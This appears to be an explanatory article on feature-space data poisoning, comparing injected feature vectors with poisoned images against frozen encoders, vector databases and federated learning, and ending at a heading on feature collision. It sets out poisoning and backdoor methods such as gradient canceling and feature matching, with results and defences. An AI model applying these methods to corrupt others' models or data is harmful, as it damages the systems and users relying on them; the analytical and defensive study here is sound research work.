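# Feature-space poisoning: injecting poisoned representations directly, and the dispute over whether such attacks are realistic

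## What feature-space poisoning is and what would make it realistic

Most machine-learning systems convert each photograph, program or sentence into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and learn from that list. In feature-space poisoning, an attacker adds feature vectors of their own choosing to the data that a model learns from or searches, and leaves the original images, files or texts unchanged. Researchers have shown that well-chosen feature vectors can do a lot of damage, but they disagree about whether anyone outside a laboratory could get such vectors into a system. In many systems the victim computes the feature vectors. If an outsider can supply only photographs, there may be no photograph that produces the harmful vectors.

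### From a photograph to a prediction

A classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten kinds of object, like one attacked in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An encoder, the part of a model that turns a raw input into a feature vector, reduces these to 512. This encoder is a neural network already trained on unlabelled photographs, and it is frozen, meaning that the victim does not train it further. The head, a small classifier on top of the encoder, multiplies the 512 numbers by a table of weights to give each of the ten classes a score. The class with the highest score is the prediction. When the victim trains the system on labelled photographs, only the head's weights change.

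The head therefore learns from pairs of a feature vector and a label, and nothing in its training checks that the vector came from a photograph. If f is the encoder and μ is the clean photographs, the head normally trains on f(μ). An attacker who adds poisoned photographs ν makes it train on f(μ) and f(ν), where f(ν) can contain only vectors that the encoder can produce. An attacker who adds vectors directly makes it train on f(μ) and ζ, where ζ can be any vectors. A feature vector z is realisable if some permitted input x gives f(x) = z. To be permitted, an image must have pixel values in the valid range, a program usually has to run, and often the input must also look harmless to a person.

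An input-space attack adds or changes raw inputs, while feature injection adds ζ directly. A feature-targeted attack is a hybrid in which the attacker first works out a harmful ζ, then searches for real inputs that produce it or come close, a step called inversion.

An attacker's write access, the ability to place or change data at a given point in the victim's system, determines which of these they can attempt. The raw data is usually the easiest point to reach, because anyone can put up a web page and developers of language models train on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an attacker who can do little more than that. The attacker has no access to the training code, the dataset or the model's weights, and no control over which pages the developer collects. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly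 Detection*, described this sort of position as having "append" permission without "write" permission, meaning that the attacker can send new data but cannot change existing data. The victim's encoder then processes whatever the attacker sends.

An attacker may also tamper with the feature vectors themselves, later in the pipeline, while they are in storage or in transit. In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different facts about the same people and train one model together. Each partner runs its own encoder and sends only the resulting feature vectors, called embeddings in that field. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, point out that a dishonest partner can craft an embedding without respecting limits on the raw input, such as valid pixel ranges. Attackers can also target vector databases, which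 store embeddings and return the ones nearest to a query. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, note that people download public datasets with the embeddings already computed and load them directly into their applications. A vector database need not train anything on what it stores, so "poisoning" one means corrupting its search results.

Finally, an attacker can change the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters, and "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. NIST lists six capabilities that an attacker might have, including control of the training data, the model and the source code, but it doesn't list feature injection separately. Someone who can add a photograph and someone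 who can add a row of 512 numbers both count as having "training data control", although the realism dispute is mostly about the difference between them.

### Aims, knowledge and capability

Poisoning attacks have three main aims. An indiscriminate attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack tries to cause the wrong answer on one or a few chosen test inputs, and the attacker would prefer that the model otherwise keep working. A backdoor attack teaches the model to link a trigger pattern to an output the attacker has picked, so that the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers usually report an attack success rate for targeted and backdoor attacks, which is the share of attacked cases that gave the result the attacker wanted. They report the drop in accuracy for indiscriminate attacks.

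The access an attack requires depends partly on its aim. An indiscriminate attack has to outweigh a large body of clean data with a small number of poisons. Researchers report that number as a poisoning fraction, the poisoned points divided by the clean ones. For example, adding 1,500 poisons to 50,000 clean photographs gives a fraction of 3 percent. A backdoor has no effect unless somebody later presents the trigger. NIST says backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data. A partner in vertical federated learning has both by default, because it supplies embeddings during training and for every prediction.

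A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers roughly divide attackers into three levels by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know how the victim computes features but have never seen the training data.

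Published attacks tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the system. Kloft and Laskov justify this with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. A system that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand attackers who know less. However, an attack that succeeds with full knowledge shows that a weakness exists but does not show whether anyone is in a position to exploit it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which used a questionnaire to find out how organisations use AI, concluded that research threat models tend to be "too generous" to the attacker. It found that poisoning research in particular assumes that the attacker can alter an impractically large fraction of the training data.

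### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" covers two rather different things, and the difference changes what inversion involves.

In the older sense, a feature is a value that someone chose to measure. Malware detectors still largely use features of this kind. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) used features that describe a Windows program's byte distribution, text strings, libraries and file structure. Each number describes a property of the same file, so the numbers constrain one another. Changing some of them arbitrarily often produces a vector that no working program has. Dolejš and colleagues call this the inverse-feature mapping problem and conclude that a realistic attack has to alter actual programs.

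In the newer sense, a feature is a number that a neural network has learned to compute, like the 512 numbers in the photograph example. No programmer chose what each number measures. Neural networks are differentiable, which helps an attacker because they can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the feature vector, then adjust the pixels to move it toward a target. But the search may not reach the target, and nobody can tell by inspecting 512 numbers whether any photograph would produce them.

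An attack can be called "feature-space" without injecting any feature vectors. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an image generator to give any picture the look of a sunrise or sunset, and used that look as the trigger for a backdoor. Earlier triggers were often a fixed patch of pixels, but here the change to the pixels depends on the picture. Their formal definition of a feature-space trojan attack requires only that the difference between the stamped input and the original not be a constant. The poison enters as ordinary images. The attacker also runs the training and releases the finished model to the public, so the attack relies on write access to the model, and objections to feature injection don't apply to it.

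### The 2012 attack on support vector machines

Early research on poisoning could often ignore the gap between inputs and features because its experiments had no such gap. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) is the standard example. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The paper's attack adds one point to the training set and moves it to wherever it does the most harm.

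The attacker starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the label of the other. They train the classifier with this point included, and measure its loss on a separate validation set:

L(x_c) = Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k f(x_k))

Here x_c is the attack point, x_k and y_k are the validation examples and their labels (+1 or −1), and f is the score from the classifier trained with x_c included. The attacker calculates which direction to move x_c to raise L fastest, takes a small step that way, retrains the classifier, and repeats until L stops rising. The calculation is possible because a small change in x_c usually changes the trained classifier smoothly.

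Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0) with a training set of 100 images. In the runs they show, a single attack point raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. In the attack images, a 7 labeled "1" gradually loses its shape as its lower stroke straightens.

Each image had 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the classifier used each pixel's brightness, divided by 255, as a feature, so the feature vector was just the rescaled image. Any 784 numbers between 0 and 1 can be rounded to give a picture that somebody could save and submit. The attack was therefore both an input-space and a feature-space attack, and the question of realisability never came up.

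Biggio and colleagues do recognise the distinction. In their introduction, they criticise earlier attacks, including Kloft and Laskov's, because in the nonlinear case an attacker could construct them only in feature space, which a real attacker "has no practical means" of accessing. ("Feature space" has yet another sense here, the abstract space in which a nonlinear support vector machine implicitly separates the classes.) In their conclusion, they name the problem of finding real-world data that would give the desired features, say that digits avoid it, and leave it open for harder cases such as spam filtering. They also flag two assumptions that would be hard for a real attacker to meet: that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic, and that the attacker controls the label on the injected point.

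### A worked example

Put an encoder between the input and the classifier, and the gap appears. A very small case is enough to show it.

Suppose a classifier is trained on two classes of 100 points each, and each point has a single feature. The feature's value is 1 for every point in class A and 3 for every point in class B. The classifier computes the mean of each class and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. The means are 1 and 3, so it classifies all 200 training points correctly.

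An attacker injects six points labelled A, each with feature 54. The mean of class A becomes (100 × 1 + 6 × 54) / 106 = 424 / 106 = 4. An ordinary A point, at 1, is now 3 away from A's mean and 2 away from B's, so the classifier assigns every ordinary A point to B. Accuracy falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, at a poisoning fraction of 6 / 200, or 3 percent.

Suppose next that the features come from an encoder, f(x) = 4x, and that a valid input x lies between 0 and 1, as a pixel's brightness does. To get a feature of 54, the attacker would need x = 13.5, which is outside this range. The largest feature a valid input can give is 4. Six poisons at 4 move the mean of class A to 124 / 106, about 1.17, and no prediction changes.

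| Poisons labelled A | Mean of class A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All 200 points correct |
| 6 with feature 54 | 4 | All 100 A points go to B |
| 6 with feature 4 | 1.17 | All 200 points correct |
| 201 with feature 4 | 3.003 | All 100 A points go to B |

As the last row shows, the attack is still possible with the encoder, but it takes many more points. To push A's mean past 3, the attacker has to supply more than 200 realisable points, more than all the clean data combined.

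Kloft and Laskov analysed a more careful version of the same trick. Their target was an anomaly detector that raises an alarm when a point lies further than some distance r from the mean of past data, and that updates the mean as new data arrives. The attacker drags the mean towards a malicious point until the detector accepts that point. The detector must also accept each poisoned point, so none can lie more than r from the current mean. A poisoned point moves the mean most when it lies exactly r away, in the direction of the malicious point. If the detector averages over a fixed number n of points, then under the simplest updating rule each poisoned point moves the mean by r/n, and the number needed grows in proportion to the distance the mean must move. If the detector averages over all past data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the number needed grows exponentially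 with that distance. Limiting individual poisoned points can therefore slow the attack slightly or almost prevent it, depending on how the detector learns.

Besides being unreachable, the 54 is easy to detect. Clean features run from 1 to 3, and a defender who knows the encoder knows that it cannot output more than 4, so any higher value must be forged. The attacker could use a smaller value, since six poisons need only exceed 36.3 to succeed, but that is still nine times the maximum. The attacker also had to know the victim's data to choose a value. An attacker who believed that class A had 10 points when it had 100 might settle on a feature of 7, which would have been enough against 10. With 100 points, it moves the mean only to 1.34, and the attack fails.

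These weaknesses lead to four questions, which apply to any attack of this kind:

1. Who can write to the representation? If only the victim's encoder produces feature vectors, the attacker is confined to raw inputs.
2. What must the attacker know about the data, the encoder, the labels and the task?
3. Could a real input produce the poisoned feature?
4. Would anybody notice the poison, either as a feature vector or as the input behind it?

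The answers affect one another. An attacker who can write feature vectors directly does not need a real input, so the third question matters much less to them. The fourth still applies, because an impossible value is easy to filter out. For an attacker who can only supply raw inputs, the third question is decisive, and it often trades off against the fourth, since an input altered enough to produce the right feature may no longer look like anything a victim would keep.

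### Three positions

Lu and colleagues take the first position, that feature injection is a step in research and not an attack in its own right. They use their poisoned features as a "building block" for making poisoned images, and say that injecting the features directly "may not be realistic".

The second is that feature injection is a practical threat wherever a system accepts representations from outside. Li and colleagues argue this about vector databases and shared embedding datasets.

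The third position is that published attacks make the danger look greater than it is, even in systems that accept representations directly. Zhao and colleagues grant that a partner in vertical federated learning can submit any embedding it likes, but they argue that it would not know what the model predicts or which classes it uses. They conclude that without that knowledge "no existing attacks remain feasible".

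Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues can both be right, because the first group considers a victim who runs the encoder and the second considers one who downloads the encoder's output from strangers. Zhao and colleagues disagree with the attack literature on a separate point. They accept that the attacker has write access but dispute the knowledge that the attacks assume the attacker has.

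## Frozen image encoders: strong poisoned features, weak poisoned images

In a 2024 paper at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, Lu and colleagues measured how much damage feature injection would do, though they doubt it is realistic. Adding poisoned feature vectors equal to 3 percent of the training set cut the accuracy of a classifier like the one described above from 89.71 percent to 53.10 percent. They then searched for normal-looking photographs that would produce those vectors, but the best they found lowered accuracy only to 83.41 percent.

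### The setting

Labelling photographs is expensive, so many developers download an encoder that somebody else has trained on unlabelled ones. They then need only enough labelled photographs to train a head. The encoders in this study come from contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the encoder to give the copies similar feature vectors and different photographs dissimilar ones. Lu and colleagues assume that the encoder is trustworthy and ask whether an attacker can still ruin the classifier through the labelled photographs.

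Their attacker knows the training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure, but can only add photographs. Each poisoned photograph starts as a clean one and keeps a clean photograph's label, so a person checking the labels should find nothing wrong as long as the picture still looks like what it was. The attack is indiscriminate. In symbols, the attacker looks for poisoned photographs ν that maximise

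l(f(μ̃); ω\*), where ω\* is the ω that minimises l(f(μ) + f(ν); ω)

Here ω is the head's weights, l is the loss, μ̃ is a clean validation set, and the plus sign means pooling the two sets. The problem is hard because ω\* depends on ν through training. Biggio and colleagues could retrain their support vector machine after every small step because they were moving one point among 100, but Lu and colleagues had to place at least 1,500 photographs among 50,000.

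They ran two versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the version they call fine-tuning, they trained the encoder on the CIFAR-10 photographs without labels, then trained the head on the same photographs with labels. (Fine-tuning usually changes the encoder too, but here the encoder stays frozen while the head is trained.) The encoder is a ResNet-18 network with 512 features, and the clean classifier gets 89.71 percent of test photographs right. In the transfer-learning version, they used ResNet-50, a larger network that its developers had already trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs. This encoder has 2,048 features, and the clean classifier gets 93.03 percent right.

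### Choosing bad weights and canceling the gradient

Lu and colleagues avoid the retraining problem by choosing the head's target weights in advance. They start with the cleanly trained weights ω and move them, up to a set distance, in the direction that makes the classifier worse. The result is the target weights ω̂, and no poisoning has happened yet. In the fine-tuning version, a head with these weights has 53.00 percent accuracy.

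The attacker then needs data that would lead the victim's own training to ω̂. Training settles where the gradient of the loss is zero, because at that point no small change in the weights reduces the loss. At ω̂ the clean data has a gradient

g = ∇_ω l(f(μ); ω̂)

that is not zero, so training on clean data alone would move the head away from ω̂ and back towards good weights. The attacker looks for poisoned features ζ with the opposite gradient, so that the two sum to zero:

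g + ∇_ω l(ζ; ω̂) = 0

In practice, the attacker starts from the features of clean photographs and adjusts them step by step to minimise ½‖g + ∇_ω l(ζ; ω̂)‖². *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) developed this method, called gradient canceling, from an earlier attack for models that the victim trains in full. Because ω̂ stays fixed, the attacker never has to retrain anything during the search. The head is linear, so its usual loss is convex, and if the gradients cancel exactly then ω̂ is a best fit to the mixed data.

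The size of each poison's contribution matters, because there are so few of them. For a linear head with the usual cross-entropy loss, one training point with feature vector z contributes the gradient

z ⊗ (p − y)

where p is the list of probabilities that the head gives to the classes, y is the correct answer written as a one and nine zeros, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the other. A point therefore contributes more if its feature vector is longer or if the head gets it more wrong. At a poisoning fraction of 3 percent, the poisons' average gradient has to be about 33 times as large as the clean data's average gradient.

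Extreme features do not always make up for small numbers. Lu, Kamath and Yu proved that some bad weights are out of reach below a certain poisoning fraction, even if the attacker can add any points at all. For a two-class logistic classifier with target weights w, the threshold is

τ = ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.28

or zero if that is negative, where ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ measures how far the clean data's gradient points along w. The 0.28 appears because of how a single point contributes in that direction. If t is the classifier's score in favour of the point's label, the contribution is −t/(1 + eᵗ). Stretching the feature vector makes t larger, but eᵗ grows much faster, so the contribution never falls below about −0.28. If ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is 0.014, for example, the attacker needs a poisoning fraction of at least 5 percent, and no set of 3 percent will do. The nearest-mean classifier in the earlier worked example has no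 such limit, since a single point placed far enough away would have moved the mean past 3.

The same threshold applies to a head on a frozen encoder, with features in place of inputs. The threshold assumes the attacker's best case, in which they can choose features directly. If each poisoned feature must come from a permitted image, the attacker has fewer points to choose from, which can raise the poisoned fraction needed but cannot lower it.

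### Turning features into images

The attacker now has harmful features ζ and needs photographs ν that produce them. Lu and colleagues write this as a compromise between two aims:

minimise (γ/2)‖f(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖μ′ − ν‖²

Here μ′ is the set of clean photographs from which the poisons start. The γ term is small when the encoder maps the poisoned images to the desired features, and the β term is small when those images still look like the originals. Lu and colleagues set γ to 1 and vary β. A large β keeps the images closer to the originals but makes their features match the desired ones less closely.

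Lu and colleagues tried two ways of turning poisoned features back into pictures. In the first, decoder inversion, they train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct a picture from its feature vector. A plain decoder gave blurry pictures because the encoder had discarded details that it did not need for telling photographs apart. They then added skip connections, which gave the decoder the encoder's intermediate calculations on the original photograph as well as its final output. The pictures became very good, but mostly because the decoder was copying the original through the skip connections and making little use of the poisoned feature. When they passed these pictures back through the encoder, the squared distance between the resulting features and the target features was still about 150.

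Feature matching adjusts the pixels directly, using a procedure adapted from feature collision, an older targeted attack. For each poisoned feature, the attacker first searches the training set for the photograph whose own feature vector is nearest and starts from that. They then repeat two steps up to 2,000 times. The first changes the pixels so that the feature vector moves towards its target. The second pulls the picture back towards the original:

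ν ← (ν + ηβμ′) / (1 + ηβ)

where η is the step size. At the initial step size of 0.1, a β of 0.25 pulls the picture about 2.4 percent of the way back each time, and a β of 0.05 about 0.5 percent. The poison then takes the label of the photograph it started from. That label may differ from the one for which the attacker designed the feature, which could cost the attack some of its strength.

Lu and colleagues also ran gradient canceling directly on the pixels, through the frozen encoder, instead of first creating poisoned features. They tried it once with no limits on the pixels and once with constraints that kept the images close to normal.

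### Results at a 3 percent poisoning fraction

The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost when the attacker adds 1,500 poisons to 50,000 clean photographs.

| What the attacker adds | Fine-tuning (clean 89.71%) | Transfer (clean 93.03%) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected features | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Gradient canceling on pixels, unconstrained | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient canceling on pixels, constrained | 2.50 | 4.40 |
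| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.11 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.44 | 33.45 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | – |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25, abnormal images removed | – | 7.21 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1, abnormal images removed | – | 6.65 |

Injected features do almost as much damage as overwriting the head's weights, which lowers performance by 36.71 points in fine-tuning and 43.50 in transfer. Training on these features produces nearly the result the attacker wants. Poisoned photographs that stay within normal limits do far less damage.

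In fine-tuning, feature matching gives pixel values within the normal range when β is 0.25. The values reach 3 times that range when β is 0.1 and 5.5 times when β is 0.05, and people can easily see the noise in both cases. The 6.30 points, rather than the 14.37, are therefore evidence of what an attacker could do with acceptable photographs.

About an eighth of the images caused two-thirds of the 21.53-point loss in the transfer version. These 181 images, out of 1,500, had pixel values outside the usual range, and when Lu and colleagues removed them before training the head, the loss shrank to 7.21 points. With the constraint weakened to β = 0.1, the loss rose to 33.45 points, but only because the outliers were worse. There were 274 abnormal images at that setting, and removing them cut the loss to 6.65 points.

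Lu and colleagues repeated the transfer test with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches. Its clean accuracy was 98.90 percent. They removed abnormal images from the feature-matching results and also tried larger poisoning fractions. The figures are again points of accuracy lost.

| What the attacker adds | 3% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected features | 46.51 | 46.51 | 46.51 | 46.51 |
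| Gradient canceling on pixels, unconstrained | 40.12 | 42.30 | 44.66 | 46.49 |
| Gradient canceling on pixels, constrained | 4.28 | 5.99 | 13.12 | 17.66 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25, abnormal images removed | 6.33 | 7.89 | 15.04 | 19.27 |

Poisoned images remained less damaging than injected features, even with a better encoder or a very large poisoning budget. With one poisoned image for every clean one, feature matching did less than half the damage that injected features did at 3 percent poisoning.

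The proportion is surprisingly steady across the other tests. With the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of pictures and captions, injected features lowered accuracy by 42.99 points and cleaned-up feature matching lowered it by 7.05. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the drops were 37.99 and 6.69 points. In all these cases, and in the fine-tuning version, normal-looking images did between 14 and 18 percent as much damage as the injected features.

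PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, is the exception. Its images look nothing like the encoder's training photographs, and Lu and colleagues trained the head on only 5,000 PatchCamelyon images. With 150 poisons, injected features lowered accuracy by 50.00 points and feature matching lowered it by 15.33, or 31 percent as much. Lu and colleagues suggest that heads are easier to poison when the new task is very different from the encoder's training data. That would matter in practice, because specialised tasks with little labelled data are a major reason people use pre-trained encoders. But a single dataset is weak evidence, and this one also differed from the others in having only two classes and a much smaller training set.

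### What the constraints are and why they matter

The constrained attack clips every pixel to the range found in clean images so that the poisoned image can still be stored. It also penalises the squared distance between the poisoned image and the original, which keeps the image recognisable.

In *SaTML Rebuttal*, Lu and colleagues answer a conference reviewer's question about the pixel limits. Before training, the victim's software rescales each colour channel by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. Clean values then lie between −2.4291 and 2.7537, and the constrained attack stays within that range. The attack adds its poisons after the rescaling, directly to the data fed to the network, so they never have to exist as image files.

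At a 3 percent poisoning fraction, the unconstrained images had values about 100 times larger than clean ones in fine-tuning and about 290 times larger in transfer. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so it cannot store a value a hundred times brighter than white. An attacker who can only upload pictures therefore could not carry out this attack, even if the victim did not screen the data. They would need write access to the rescaled data, which is almost as demanding as write access to the features. Lu and colleagues say that these attacks are still worth studying because many victims do not screen their data. In their reply, they accept that out-of-range poisons "could be unrealistic", and say they report them to show how much harder the problem becomes once the constraints apply.

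The constraints weaken gradient canceling more when the encoder is frozen. They reduce its damage by 27.04 points, while Lu and colleagues report that similar constraints reduce it by about 10 points at the same poisoning fraction when the victim trains the whole network.

### Whether a defender would notice

The reviewers also prompted a test with Sever, a defence that calculates each training point's gradient, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the points furthest out in that direction. In this test, Sever removed as many points as there were poisons, a number a real defender would not usually know. *SaTML Rebuttal* reports these losses for fine-tuning at a 3 percent poisoning fraction.

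| Poisoned images | Points lost before Sever | Points lost after Sever |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling, unconstrained | 29.54 | 1.10 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | 3.39 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 5.60 |
| Gradient canceling, constrained | 2.50 | 1.30 |

With the defence in place, the strongest attack became the weakest, while feature matching with the tighter constraint lost almost none of its effectiveness and outperformed all the others. An attacker who expects any screening therefore does better with subtle images, even though they do limited damage.

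The Sever test covered poisoned images but not injected features, so it does not settle whether a defender would notice the latter. They might be hard to spot. In fine-tuning, the injected features were only 4 × 10⁻² larger than normal ones at 3 percent poisoning, and they fell within the normal range from 20 percent upwards. Both are far below the 54 in the earlier worked example. One reason such small features are enough is probably that the gradients of clean points partly cancel out, while the attacker can make the gradients of all the poisoned points align.

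The earlier paper also provides some indirect evidence. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested Sever on a linear classifier that classifies handwritten digits directly from their pixels. Because there is no encoder, adding an image is the same as injecting a feature. At 3 percent poisoning, gradient canceling lowered accuracy by 22.79 points before Sever and 12.81 after it. When they clipped the poisons to the clean range, it lowered accuracy by 11.28 points before Sever and 9.66 after. Since much of the damage remained, these results suggest that a defender who receives feature vectors from outside should not expect this kind of screening to be enough.

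### How much the attacker must know

All of these attacks use the exact weights of the victim's encoder. One reviewer asked what happens when the attacker has the wrong encoder. Lu and colleagues took the unconstrained images they had made for ResNet-18 and used them to train a head on a ResNet-50 encoder. The images caused a drop of 6.23 points, compared with 29.54 points on ResNet-18.

This limitation leaves a victim who trains a private encoder fairly safe, but if the victim downloads a popular one, the attacker has a good chance of guessing which. Lu and colleagues used encoder weights that Meta and OpenAI had posted online. The attacker also has to know the clean training data to calculate g, an assumption that is harder to justify for a company's own labelled photographs than for a public benchmark.

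### A building block

Lu and colleagues say that feature injection may not be realistic but don't explain why. Their remark follows if the victim runs the encoder. An attacker who could bypass the encoder would have broken into the victim's system, and could probably do something simpler, such as overwriting the head.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) similarly says that altering a dataset's features can be difficult while altering its labels is easy, and studies label changes for that reason.

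The injected features are useful as targets for feature matching. Computing poisoned features first and then finding images that match them works better than optimizing the pixels directly. On the same problem, feature matching with β = 0.25 does 6.30 points of damage, compared with 2.50 for constrained gradient canceling on pixels.

The injected features also show how much damage would be possible if inversion were perfect. Their 36.61-point drop shows that the head is easy to poison, so the 2.50-point drop reflects the difficulty of getting the right features out of the encoder. In their reply to reviewers, Lu and colleagues describe the injected-feature result as an upper limit on feature matching. The limit is only approximate, because gradient canceling targets one particular set of bad weights and others might be worse. In the transfer version with as many poisons as clean photographs,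 feature matching with β at 0.1 slightly exceeded it, causing a drop of 43.40 points compared with 43.02 for injected features.

The study does not establish whether suitable photographs do not exist or the search failed to find them. Feature matching improved on the direct method, so at least one earlier search had missed better poisons, and a future method could improve on feature matching. The 6 or 7 points are therefore what attackers could do with the methods of 2024, and a frozen encoder may not always protect its head that well. Lu and colleagues found the result surprising because it's well known that tiny changes to a picture can change its features a great deal.

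### The reviewers' doubts

One reviewer thought the fine-tuning version impractical because it uses the same photographs to train the encoder and then the head. Lu and colleagues replied in *SaTML Rebuttal* that researchers commonly use this arrangement to measure an encoder's quality. They also described a scenario in which a company trains an encoder on its existing surveillance footage, then trains a head on labelled clips to recognise unusual events. The company later retrains the head after collecting more footage, some of which could be poisoned.

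In this scenario, the attacker can get a clip into the training data, and a clean-looking clip would probably get the label the attacker expects. But a person walking past a camera cannot set each pixel to a calculated value, so the attacker would have to alter the stored footage. The scenario also doesn't explain how the attacker would know the encoder and the rest of the company's data. The transfer version is easier to defend as realistic, because people do download encoders and train heads on photographs from the web.

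The same reviewer objected to very high poisoning rates. Lu and colleagues agreed that poisoning half the training set "could be impractical", and said they included that rate to show what an especially strong attack could do. This is a reasonable use of such a rate, and the results support the sceptical side, because even then normal-looking poisoned images were much less effective than the injected features.

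Reviewers also pointed out that most of the attack's components came from earlier work. Lu and colleagues agreed, and said they aimed to test existing attacks in a new setting. They declined a request to extend the method to text encoders, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way pixels can. An attacker has to delete, reorder or replace whole words, and it is unclear how to calculate the best change.

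### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later research has made progress on a related problem, where the poisoner controls all of the training data. Owners of photographs can turn them into "unlearnable examples" by adding faint noise before publishing them, so that anyone who trains a model on them without permission gets a useless one. The model learns to associate the noise with the labels and ignores the content. Lu and colleagues tested a well-known version in 2024 and found that it barely worked on a frozen encoder. In the fine-tuning version of the test, accuracy fell by 74.84 points when the victim trained the whole network from scratch, 26.43 when the victim trained the whole network starting from the pre-trained encoder, and 7.55 when the encoder was frozen. With the frozen encoder, altering every photograph in the training set did about as much damage as adding 1,500 photographs made by feature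 matching.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. They compared the features of clean and altered photographs in a network with frozen, pre-trained early layers. In those layers, the features were almost identical, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1. The added noise is mostly fine detail, while pre-trained early layers respond mainly to the broader patterns found in natural images, so most of the noise never reaches the layers that are still learning.

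Wang and colleagues used this to design noise that resembles natural patterns in the early layers. On CIFAR-10, with the early layers of an ImageNet network frozen, the victim's accuracy was 65.19 percent with the older noise and 32.96 percent with the new noise. This narrows the gap, but the setting is easier than that of Lu and colleagues because the victim still trains the deeper layers, which the noise can corrupt, and the attacker alters every photograph.

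Wang and colleagues also tried tailoring the older type of noise to one particular set of pre-trained weights. Accuracy fell to 28 percent when the victim used exactly those weights, but was 45 percent or higher when the victim used different ones. They conclude that protection cannot rely on knowing the weights, because such situations "do not exist in reality". That seems too strong given how many people download the same few encoders, but it shows how much researchers disagree about whether an attacker can know the victim's weights, which Lu and colleagues simply assume.

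The other main limit is the amount of data, and there has been little progress on it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, developed noise that ties each altered photograph to a wrong class, and tested it on victims who start from a pre-trained network and train all of it. With every photograph altered, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.10 percent to 14.40 percent. With 10 percent altered, it was 83.06 percent, close to the 83.13 percent a victim would have got by discarding those photographs. The noise had made them useless without harming what the model learned from the rest, which does not help an indiscriminate attacker who can add only 3 percent.

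Attackers with other aims do much better against frozen encoders. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested backdoors in a setting close to the transfer version above. The victim takes an encoder trained on the STL-10 photographs and trains a head on CIFAR-10. The attacker knows nothing about the encoder and can only add a trigger to some photographs and label them as the target class. Poisoned photographs made up 20 percent of that class, or roughly 2 percent of the whole training set. Two standard triggers succeeded on 92.21 and 89.12 percent of test photographs from other classes, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed around 85 percent.

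The difference probably arises because gradient canceling needs specific feature vectors, which most pictures don't produce, while a backdoor needs only a trigger that shifts the features consistently. The head learns whatever that shift is, so the attacker doesn't have to find an image that produces a chosen feature vector. Zhang and colleagues also found that the poisons were hard to filter out, because when training changes only the head, poisoned photographs stay mixed in with clean ones in feature space. One detection method that groups similar features found none of the photographs with the second trigger.

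Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), members of the same research group, return to targeted attacks in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They argue that average success rates hide large differences between targets. In 900 attacks on photographs of planes, against networks trained from scratch with a 1 percent poisoning budget, the average success rate was 78.94 percent. More than half of the attacks worked every time, while 17.44 percent worked less than 40 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues use the poisoning threshold τ from the 2023 paper to predict which targets will be difficult, without running an attack. They too give the attacker full knowledge of the model, because attacks prepared on a substitute model suffer a "severe performance drop".

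## Feature collision: when a chosen feature can be reached from a real input

Lu and colleagues had to search for photographs with feature vectors that perhaps no photograph has. An attacker with a narrower aim can avoid this problem by choosing the feature vector of a real photograph. Feature collision, the older targeted attack from which Lu and colleagues adapted feature matching, works this way.

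### The Poison Frogs attack

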